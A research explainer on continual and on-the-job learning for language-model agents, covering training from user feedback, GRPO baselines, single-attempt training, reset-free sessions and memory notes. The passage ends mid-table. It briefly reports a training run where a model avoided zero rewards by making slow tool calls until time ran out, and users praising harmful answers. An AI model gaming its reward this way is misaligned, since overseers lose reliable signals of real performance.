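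The method also trains the model towards the action a user suggests without first testing that action. If a user says "you should have checked the file first", training makes the model more likely to check the file because it understands the advice, although nobody has observed what checking would have achieved. If the user is wrong, the model learns the user's mistake. Only a later deployment of the updated model can show whether the new behaviour works.

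Song and colleagues propose another use of the reply, which is to train the model to predict the feedback its own attempt will receive. This is closer to learning cause and effect, and it addresses Sutton's complaint that language models do not learn to predict what will happen. The training improved results on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, but a judge model wrote the feedback, so the trained model learned to predict a judge's reactions.

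### Results on 14,000 old conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested self-distillation on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. They used 14,000 conversations from a subset, about 3 percent of the collection, chosen because users complained, corrected the model or asked for revisions. These conversations yielded about 50,000 triples. The table gives scores before and after training.

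| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

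AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model to judge answers, IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Most gains are small. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but got worse on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Curating the conversations also helped. When Qwen3-8B learned from 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 for curated ones, and its hard-prompt score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

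The responses in these logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data were off-policy. Without those models' probabilities, the researchers had to use a biased approximation. Many of the complaints may also be about mistakes the newer models would not have made. Still, the gains did not come from copying the older models, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

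In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B learned online from reactions to its own responses, but another language model played the user. Qwen3-4B learned to write concisely and casually, and after 50 interactions it beat its original version in over 85 percent of comparisons. When the simulated user reversed its preferences, Qwen3-4B adapted again.

### Votes and hints in OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 system that trains the model behind the assistant while people use it. After each action, a judge model reads what came next, such as a reply, a test result or a change on the screen.

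The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 on the action, and if it votes several times, the majority becomes the reward. If it finds a useful correction in the reaction, it also writes a short hint. If a user replies "you should have checked the file first", the vote would be −1 and the hint might be "Read the file before answering." The software adds the hint to the original prompt and compares the model's probabilities with and without it, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the raw reply. The −1 vote makes the whole response less likely, while the hint can raise the probability of a command that opens the file.

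The system adds the two training losses, which are the quantities that training tries to lower:

L = w_vote · L_vote + w_hint · L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. Hints are more informative than votes, but they are less frequent because every scored action gets a vote, while only some reactions contain a correction.

A bad hint can push the model towards text it would almost never write, which makes training unstable. The judge therefore writes three candidate hints, and the system picks the one that best preserves the model's list of likely next tokens. In the assistant experiments, the system also caps the counted change in each token's log-probability at 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

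Wang and colleagues tested the assistant on school mathematics problems with three users, all played by Qwen3-32B: a student doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher commenting on it. They counted the sessions until the assistant's first response suited the user in three sessions in a row. When all three users shared one model, this took about 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the model's weights unchanged, took 14.5. When each user had a separate model, training took 15.0 sessions and Mem0 took 15.1, so training had a clear advantage over Mem0 only when the users shared a model.

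The users had simple preferences. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!" The assistant worked with real files, but the test measured only its writing style.

The same paper also trains agents that run terminal commands, operate graphical interfaces, repair software and call tools. For agents that call tools, adding the judge's votes on individual steps to the reward for the final outcome raised the score on competition mathematics from 0.19 to 0.25. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, it raised the score on the training tasks themselves from 0.31 to 0.33. These agents' actions have effects outside a conversation, and a computer rather than a person determines the result. However, the agents acted in sandboxes, which are isolated environments built for training.

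### Rewriting answers after complaints

Meta researchers had already trained models on WildChat in September 2025. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 26.5 percent of WildChat's user messages repeat a request with feedback, while 1.25 percent contain praise. After the fifth turn, requests with feedback make up 83 percent of messages.

In their first method, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory response using the user's feedback, and training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. In the second, which covers requests without feedback, the model writes 64 responses, and a reward model ranks them using a summary of what the user seemed to prefer in earlier conversations. Training then makes the best response more likely relative to the worst.

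Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B to avoid training on the output of GPT models. This weakens the link between action and reaction, because the users never saw the Llama responses that the training corrects. For example, a user's request that ChatGPT add statistics is a fair criticism of Llama's response only if Llama also left them out.

OpenAI's o3 judged each model's responses against ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5 percent of the comparisons before training and 52.0 percent after training on the rewrites. When the model wrote the new responses without seeing the old ones or the feedback, Llama won 46.3 percent after the same training. The users' feedback therefore explains about 6 of the 20 points gained. In a separate study, ten people preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time, but this comparison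 does not isolate the effect of feedback.

The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. The gain on user-based tests was 23.4 points when a reward model removed low-quality examples, but only 2.5 points without that filter.

Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, but with simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. The location of each mistake came from human annotations, so the feedback was far more reliable than an ordinary user's guess.

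### Training on the code that users keep

The clearest gains in a live product come from Tencent. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved code completion in its assistant CodeBuddy. More than 10,000 Tencent Cloud developers used it each day, averaging 273 requests each.

Where Tab's training scores a suggestion, Echo's training uses the code that the user ends up with:

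1. The software records the code before and after the cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion.
2. It waits until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code.
3. It takes whatever now stands in the gap as the correct answer.
4. A language model shortens this code to a piece that a user could check within seconds, and a verifier removes faulty code and secrets such as passwords.
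5. Training teaches the model to predict the remaining code from its surroundings.

The main training set had 50,000 examples, with roughly one empty answer for every ten that contained code, so that the model also learned when to suggest nothing. Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent overall, and from 25.01 to 37.55 percent among external users.

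The share of all code that came from the assistant also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent inside the company and from 36.05 to 40.58 percent outside. As with Tab, withholding bad suggestions could raise the acceptance rate, but it would not by itself raise this share. Dong and colleagues present the internal result as a trend over months rather than a randomised comparison, so changes in the users or their projects may have contributed.

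Echo learns by imitating what developers did after a suggestion, so their hidden reasons are a problem here too. The final code can also contain suggestions the developer accepted unchanged, in which case the model trains partly on its own output. The developer's approval makes this safer than training on unchecked output, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes leave quick hacks in place. They tested only code completion and left agents that take many steps to future work.

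### How noisy user replies are

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, EMNLP 2025) gives reasons to doubt that user replies are good training data. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and some users praised a model for giving harmful answers when it should have refused. A developer who rewards praise would reinforce those answers.

They then had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to requests that had led to complaints, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on the results. These are the scores with WildChat data:

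| Model and benchmark | Before training | New responses from scratch | New responses using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, but hurt on the longer and harder requests in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and that learning to guess unstated wishes makes a model follow those instructions less closely. For example, a user who gets a pasta recipe may reply that it should be vegan. A model trained to give the revised recipe in response to the original request would learn to make pasta vegan without being asked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to check for this problem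 in real conversations, and it classified only 48 percent of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless dispute the conclusion that feedback is a poor signal, arguing that the language models used to judge responses often miss real corrections. On 1,000 examples of real feedback, a large model's revisions resolved the user's issue 89 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without it. For a small model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue, the judge preferred it in just 34 percent of cases for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

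The figures for real conversations are weak evidence, because "resolved" there means that the revision did what the feedback asked, which favors a model that has read the feedback. The automatic measure also agreed poorly with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The planted errors are better evidence, since the correct answer was known and the kappa was 0.81. But when the large model fixed a planted error with feedback and not without it, the judge preferred the corrected revision just 55 percent of the time. Benchmarks that rely on such judges may therefore understate what models learn from users. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions rather than trained models, so they have not shown that better judging would reverse the losses on WildBench.

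### Choosing which feedback to learn from

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method meant to separate useful corrections from personal wishes before training. It splits each reply into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A "Fix" is something every valid answer needs, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is a preference compatible with that request, such as wanting an analogy from cooking. A "Null" part gives no reliable direction, for instance because the user has moved on to an unrelated request.

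Self-distillation trains one set of added weights on the Fixes, so the Fixes become default behaviour. A second set is trained on the Specs to check whether a finished answer needs a further change. Null parts do not influence training. In the real conversations that Li and colleagues used, only about a fifth of the parts were Fixes and nearly two fifths were Null.

On MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, the selective method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while plain self-distillation raised it only to 49.6. For Ministral3-14B, the selective method raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while plain self-distillation lowered it to 48.7. Selection therefore helped even though the simulated users were unusually helpful. By Li and colleagues' criteria, the first feedback was relevant, specific and actionable in 97.0 percent of simulated tasks but only 50.4 percent of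 real ones.

After training on real feedback, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. The advantage of sorting feedback carries over to real replies. However, those replies came from old conversations with GPT models, and the benchmarks measure the quality of answers rather than the results of actions.

### Whose reactions, and to which actions

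The results above come from very different kinds of experience:

| Result | Who or what reacted | Whose actions they were | Effects outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, code completion | Users of a live product | The deployed model's and the users' own | Changes to real code, but no measure of whether it worked |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, benchmarks | Real users in old logs | GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's | Only those that users reported |
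| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal style | Simulated users | The trained model's | None |
| Jin and colleagues, conversations | Real users in old logs | ChatGPT's, later replaced by Llama's | Only those that users reported |
| Jin and colleagues, reasoning | Simulated users | Stored solutions | None |
| Wang and colleagues, personal assistant | Simulated users | The trained model's | Changes to homework files, but a test of style only |
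| Wang and colleagues, general agents | Tools and simulated environments | The trained models' | Yes, inside sandboxes |
| Li and colleagues, MemoryBench | Simulated users | The trained models' | None |
| Li and colleagues, real feedback | Real users in old logs | GPT models' | Only those that users reported |

None of these studies trains an agent on the effects of its own multi-step actions for real users, though Cursor's live training of Composer comes closer.

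Old conversations can contain some evidence about the outside world. A user may run a chatbot's code and report that it crashed, which is an observed effect of that code. But the conversation includes only what the user chose to mention, and users may not report code that works or notice damage that appears later. An agent that runs the code itself can record every error message. It still needs the user's reply to learn about problems that no test covers, such as a program that runs without errors but does the wrong job.

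## Learning when each situation happens only once

Even when a deployed agent's log includes every error message and frank feedback from the user, it may record only one attempt at the task. In simulation, a developer can reset the task to the same starting state and let the agent try again. Much of today's agent training relies on these resets.

### Four attempts from one starting point

Suppose that a training environment contains a program with a bug. The developer makes four identical copies, and the agent tries to fix the bug in each. Two attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, and two fail and earn 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each reward with the average of the group:

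A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4) / 4

The average is 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The policy gradient uses these advantages instead of the raw rewards. All four attempts began with the same files and instructions, so task difficulty cannot explain why some did better. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the task has no effect on the weights.

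Training subtracts the group average from each attempt's reward as a baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the attempt being scored. The group average includes that attempt's own reward, but here this only shrinks each advantage to three quarters of what a comparison with the other three attempts would give.

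A good baseline mainly reduces noise. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 percent rate. If the developer knows each task's rate and uses it as the baseline, success has an advantage of +0.9 on a hard task and +0.1 on an easy one. If the developer knows only the overall rate of 50 percent, both advantages are +0.5, and training reinforces routine successes as strongly as rare ones. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the developer needs almost three times as many attempts for the same precision.

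With only one attempt, the group average equals the reward and the advantage is always zero. GRPO then learns nothing at all.

### A conversation that nobody can replay

Raymond Feng described this problem in a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. In *Learning on the job*, Feng (2026) explains that simulated tasks can be replayed because the training software can return to the initial state and run another attempt. A company training an agent inside its own customer-support system cannot restart a conversation this way. The log contains what the agent said and how the customer responded, but not how the same customer would have responded to a different reply.

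If the agent's replies vary at random, the developer can still estimate their average effects, as in the earlier example of running tests first. But the developer cannot compare two replies to the same customer at the same moment, which is the comparison GRPO needs.

Feng is optimistic because human support workers learn from conversations they cannot repeat. He lists three ways a model might learn this way: self-distillation, learning directly from written feedback, and software that searches logs for recurring failures and builds training data from them. Self-distillation has produced specific new behaviours but remains narrow, no general method exists for learning from written feedback, and people still do much of the reading and selecting of logs. Feng presents an agent that learns from all its interactions, across tasks and users, as a goal.

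### Tasks that are easy to check but hard to repeat

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that being able to replay a task matters as much as having answers a computer can check. He calls a domain "grindable" if a developer can run many parallel attempts against an identical simulator. He uses this to explain why agents improved faster at coding than at computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications.

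Checking whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop is easy, but a thousand agents cannot practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. A developer can build a copy of the site, but Patel considers this too laborious to do on a large scale. He also mentions other obstacles, including a shortage of good visual training data.

By late 2026, progress on computer use was no longer slow. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a success rate of 86.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 on a test of desktop tasks, and gentic.news puts the human rate at 72.4 percent. Its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. On Steel's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent of them in the benchmark authors' own run. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 later completed 32.0 percent, and Claude Fable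 5.1 completed 41.7 percent of a version with modified tasks and grading. Agents have also become faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, from OpenAI, reports a score of 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

These results make Patel's example outdated, but they fit his explanation fairly well. He expected rapid progress once AI could build faithful copies of applications. OSWorld 2.0 uses virtual machines and self-hosted websites that a developer can restore after each attempt. Developers are also making it possible to replay more kinds of professional work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning the workflows of a contracting-software company into training tasks.

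However, the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from replayable training, because the models also improved in other ways. Agents still fail most of the long tasks, and a lack of practice websites may not be the main reason. *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, guess instead of asking, and skip checks.

Patel's argument is stronger for court cases, elections and new businesses. A lawyer who wins after dropping a weak claim cannot run the same trial again with the claim included. The result may come months or years later, after thousands of other decisions, many by other people, have also affected it.

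### Which action earned the reward

When an agent takes many actions and gets a single result at the end, as in Composer's long sessions, the result does not show which actions led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt may contain useful steps, which training then penalises too.

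In simulation, a developer can save the environment halfway through and then run the rest several times with and without a particular step, but no one can do this with a real lawsuit.

A developer can instead train a value model, also called a critic, to estimate the chance of success at each point in a task. An action's advantage is then the change in that estimate, and the actual reward replaces the estimate at the end. Here is an invented debugging task that fails:

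| Action | Estimate before | Estimate or result after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Edit the wrong file | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Submit without testing | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The advantages add up to −0.5. If training had compared the final result with a single baseline of 0.5, each of the three actions would have received that full penalty. With a critic, training encourages the agent to read the log even though the attempt failed.

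A single rise in the estimate can also be luck. If the log happens to reveal an easy bug, the estimated chance of success rises because the bug is easy, even though reading logs doesn't always help that much. The critic needs many similar cases to average out this luck.

*Trust the Critic More* (2026) shows that a critic can allow training without collecting the final reward each time, which would help when outcomes arrive late. But the critic has to learn from complete attempts, and the method goes through the same training data repeatedly. A company that has launched three products has little data for training a critic of product launches.

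### One user and two years of tasks

Cursor's A/B test of Composer found that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often. Suppose a developer wants to detect a relative gain of that size in an agent that currently succeeds on 80 percent of tasks. The new rate would be about 81.8 percent, so the difference d is 0.01824. A common rule of thumb gives the number of tasks needed for each version:

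n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01824² ≈ 7,700

The rule assumes independent tasks, an even split between the two versions, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of this size. (A fuller formula gives about 7,300.)

A product with 10,000 users who each do 20 tasks a day would supply the 15,400 tasks needed for both versions in under two hours. A single user would need 770 days, or about two years. Over that time, the user's projects, software and colleagues would probably change, and the early results might no longer apply. The developer would also have to keep both versions of the agent fixed throughout.

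Larger effects are much easier to find. Detecting a rise from 80 to 90 percent takes about 200 tasks per version, which one user could supply in 20 days. One person's data can therefore reveal a serious recurring mistake, but not the small improvements that Cursor measured.

Patel reaches a similar conclusion about products that already learn online. These products learn the same thing from a very large number of users, but a shared training run cannot provide knowledge of how one organisation works.

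This calculation counts each task only as a success or failure. Written corrections, which the token-level methods in the previous section can use, may immediately settle a question that weeks of results would leave unclear. But they work best for facts that somebody already knows, and perhaps nobody knows which of two sales strategies would have kept a customer.

### Learning without the other attempts

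When a real task allows only one attempt, a value model can supply the missing baseline. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a stabilised form of GRPO. Each batch contained 128 attempts, with one at each of 128 tasks for the single-attempt method and eight at each of 16 tasks for GRPO. The model trained with single attempts solved 29.8 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0 percent for GRPO. On the competition mathematics test AIME 2025, it scored 97.3 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for GRPO. Hou and colleagues also used the method to train the open model GLM-5.2.

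They then simulated users whose tastes change. A judge model first rewarded cute writing, then a melodramatic teenage style, then a classical one. The writing model adapted to each change faster when the baseline was a value model than when it was the average of the last 128 rewards. Just after a change, that average still reflects rewards from before it. If the model had been succeeding 90 percent of the time, its first answer in the newly preferred style would get an advantage of only +0.1. A value model that had already lowered its estimate to 0.1 would give that answer an advantage of +0.9.

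Hou and colleagues found that the value model needed extensive training before reinforcement learning began, because poor early estimates lead to poor updates. They also acknowledge that adapting to real users would require stronger safeguards, monitoring and privacy review than their simulation did.

Hu and colleagues avoid a value model by comparing each reward with the average for a whole batch of different tasks, like the overall 50 percent baseline in the example of easy and hard tasks. In a controlled comparison, one attempt at each of 128 mathematics problems worked about as well as four attempts at each of 32. The single-attempt version was ahead by an average of 0.43 percentage points over 30 evaluations, less than the usual change between neighbouring checkpoints. Covering more problems apparently made up for the noisier baseline.

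However, all the problems came from a set of 1,460, and the model attempted each one about 350 times over the comparison's 3,945 updates. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can learn without making several attempts at a problem at once, but it provides little evidence about situations that never recur.

Hu and colleagues' results on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, are more relevant. After 12,800 training attempts, their agent completed 98.3 percent of tasks in the test's "seen" settings and 96.5 percent in its "unseen" ones. Learning from pooled attempts can evidently carry over to new situations if they are similar enough to the old ones. Lawsuits probably differ from each other more than kitchens do, and a developer has to decide which lawsuits are similar before pooling them.

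### Rebuilding the real situation

Another option is to turn a real case into a simulation and practise there. Patel speculates about "dreaming", in which a model builds practice environments from what it has seen at work and updates its weights by training in them. He compares this to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that could probably beat a novice human at an Atari game after two hours of play. For every step in the real game, it played dozens in its own simulation. Patel calls the idea much more speculative for agents because the world is far harder to simulate than a game.

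Feng gives two examples of how small flaws in a simulation can distort what an agent learns. In one training run, network problems made about 10 percent of tool calls fail, and the model's responses became steadily shorter although the reward did not penalise length. If every failed call ruined an attempt, an attempt with 5 calls would have no failed calls 59 percent of the time, and one with 20 calls only 12 percent. In another run, the software discarded attempts that exceeded a time limit instead of scoring them as failures, so on hard problems the model could avoid a zero reward by making many slow tool calls until time ran out.

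Feng therefore favours training in the real workflow, even though situations there cannot be replayed. A rebuilt case also has to assume some of the answers. A developer can simulate how a judge would respond to a different argument, but nobody observed how the real judge would have responded.

### Working through tasks without a reset

Resets also hide how one task affects the next. They are an old concern in robotics. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues note in *Persistent Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* that returning a real environment to its starting state after each trial often takes extensive engineering or human supervision. Office agents face a related problem because they leave files, notes and mistakes behind.

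In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in one continuous session. In GAIA2, a simulated smartphone for testing personal assistants, messages, files and application data carried over from one task to the next. In the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, the conversation and the agent's own files carried over, but each task began from the correct version of the code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well as they did when the tasks were run separately, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average.

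All three models did less work per task, often because they reused what they had already learned or written. This reuse could also spread errors. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and later tasks reused it with the same limit. Runs with scripts that assumed a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for runs with scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. Froger and colleagues point out that this comparison is observational, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

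They then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, inside continuing sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, begins with a history of about 100,000 tokens that contains both successes and failures. The model continues through six more tasks, and the reward for each depends partly on those that follow:

R_i = 0.85 · r_i + 0.15 · (average of r for the later tasks)

Here r_i is the reward for task i alone, and the last task keeps its own reward. If an agent completes a task but leaves behind a faulty script, so that the average reward on later tasks is 0.4, it receives 0.91 for the task. If the later average is 0.9, it receives 0.985.

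All the training tasks were smartphone tasks, but the largest gains were in programming. The table shows the percentage of SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved.

| Training | Separate sessions | One continuing session |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks, fresh start | 46.3 | 24.4 |
| Six tasks in a row, fresh start | 47.6 | 36.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 |
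| Seq-RL: six tasks after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Ordinary training on separate tasks did not improve performance in a continuing session. Most of the improvement came from practising after a long history, while training on sequences of tasks mainly made the agent more efficient. Removing the reward for later tasks lowered the score from 42.0 to 39.1, but the margins of error overlap, so there is only weak evidence that agents learned to leave things in a good state for later tasks.

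Despite the paper's title, Seq-RL depends on replay. The software saves the complete state of the agent and its environment at the end of the long history, then runs eight continuations from that point and compares their rewards. A company cannot do this with real customers because it cannot return them to an earlier state of mind. A developer could try running one continuation instead of eight and using a value model as the baseline, as Hou and colleagues do for separate tasks, but neither paper tests that combination.

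## Keeping experience in notes or putting it into the weights

An agent's experience can persist in the context of the current session, in notes that it can look up in later sessions, or in its weights. When Froger and colleagues ran agents without resets, the agents reused findings and scripts from earlier tasks, although their weights stayed the same.

| Where the experience goes | Who benefits | How much data it takes | How it fails |
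|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | One session | A single remark or error message | The session ends, or a summary leaves the point out |
| Stored notes | One customer, or anyone who can read the notes | One episode for a specific rule | The agent does not find the note, misapplies it, or trusts a false one |
| Weights | Everyone who uses that checkpoint | Usually thousands of sessions | Old skills fade, and a false lesson is hard to find and remove |

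Suppose a user mentions that the company's tests fail unless a local database is running. The agent can use this fact until the session ends if it is only in the context. If the agent saves it in a note, the company's other agents can use it the next day. Training it into shared weights would spread it to millions of users who have no such database. A habit like reading a file before editing it is useful to nearly everyone, so it is a better candidate for the weights.

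Patel says that after he rewrites a bad paragraph himself, a model makes better suggestions for the next one, but it loses that grasp of his style when the session ends. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the example in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and replies that Patel could save a few such exercises and load them at the start of each session.

### An agent with fixed weights and a notebook

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026; unrelated to Feng's talk of the same name) tests how much an agent can learn through notes alone. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system in the study.

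The agent handles customer requests at a simulated bank, with the model GPT-5.2 playing the customer. An attempt succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. There are 97 tasks, and the agent attempts each one four times, finishing a round of all 97 before it starts the next. It can always search about 700 policy documents. The three conditions differ in what happens after an attempt:

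- **No memory:** the agent keeps nothing.
- **Verdict:** the agent learns only whether it succeeded, and writes a rule of the form "WHEN this situation arises, THEN do this". After a failure, it may record only what to avoid.
- **Correction:** after a failure, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions and can write that into a rule.

| Model and condition | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |
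|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Mistral Large learned less from verdicts, but what it learned was more reliable. After solving a task, it solved the same task again in the next round 88 percent of the time with verdicts, compared with 65 percent with corrections.

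These gains come from repeating the same tasks, and in the correction condition the agent has already received the answer. Tablan and colleagues argue that the notes do more than store answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the notes also help another model. Mistral Large reached 28.9 percent with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0 percent with its own. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so this shows that another model can use the rules, not that they apply to new problems. First attempts, which do test the notes on new problems, went no better than without memory, even though the notes covered most of the other tasks by the end of the first round. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule.

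Giving Mistral Large the correct actions after every earlier failure was often not enough, and it still failed 74 tasks in the fourth round. The feedback was also always accurate, which feedback in a real company would not be.

### Training a model on its own lessons

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, use notes as a step towards new weights. (They work at Microsoft and are a different team from the one behind Tencent's Echo.) Their method has five steps:

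1. **Collect.** The deployed model works in the user's environment, and software records its actions and the text that came back.
2. **Extract.** The model reads a recorded session and writes down general lessons, without any reward or correct answer to guide it.
3. **Accumulate.** It goes through 15 to 50 sessions in this way, adding new lessons to the list until it reaches a length limit. It repeats the process ten times, which gives ten different lists.
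4. **Train.** The software takes further sessions and cuts each one off just before an action. The model writes the next response without seeing the lessons, and a frozen copy that does see them scores every token. Self-distillation then moves the model towards the copy's probabilities.
5. **Redeploy.** The updated model collects new sessions, and the cycle starts again.

The developer never has to restart the user's environment, so the method works where GRPO cannot. The drawback, as with self-distillation from user replies, is that nobody tests the responses written in step 4 before the model learns from them.

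Dong, Ye and colleagues tested the method on two text games whose rules the models had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target in a 6-by-6 grid. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| | Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Lessons in the context | 23.8 | 18.2 |
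| After training on the lessons | 31.1 | 21.4 |

More rounds improved the results further. Writing lessons was essential. When the researchers used raw session records in Sokoban instead, the model won 10.9 percent of games with the records in its context and 7.8 percent after training on them. The training step also needed 1,280 or 6,400 games per round, far more than the notes did.

The games differ greatly from deployment. A session lasts at most five turns, the model can see the whole situation, and the result of each move appears at once. Frozen Lake may not test new situations. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, as in the game's original instructions, there are only 21 ways to place two holes in the other seven squares. A test on 128 maps must then repeat layouts, and the model probably saw most of them in training. The experiments show that the cycle can run without rewards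 or resets, but they give little evidence of how well it would work with a vague request from a user who replies a day later.

### The saxophone and the notebook

Patel thinks notes can never be enough for whole jobs. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and writes notes for the next. He argues that no notes would let the last student play well on the first attempt, however long the line, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

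Nathan Lambert, whose book on learning from human feedback was mentioned earlier, took the opposite view in 2025. He considers continual learning a problem of building better systems around models. He thinks models already pick up subtle context quickly, but hardly anyone has given them the full context of a job. By one model's estimate, everything he had published in his newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already read at once. He expects larger contexts and better retrieval to produce something that looks just like continual learning. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar case, arguing that updating weights during use tends to erase old skills or has too little data to achieve much.

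Patel's analogy leaves out that a language model is not a beginner. Its notes are like those one trained saxophonist leaves for another about a particular band. Patel's analogy fits better where the model lacks the underlying skill.

The most direct test is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* by Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego (2026). They gave the small model Qwen3.5-9B a series of 22 tasks from one code repository, and similar series from a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task. The agents' "notes" were complete records of earlier attempts.

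| What carried over between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
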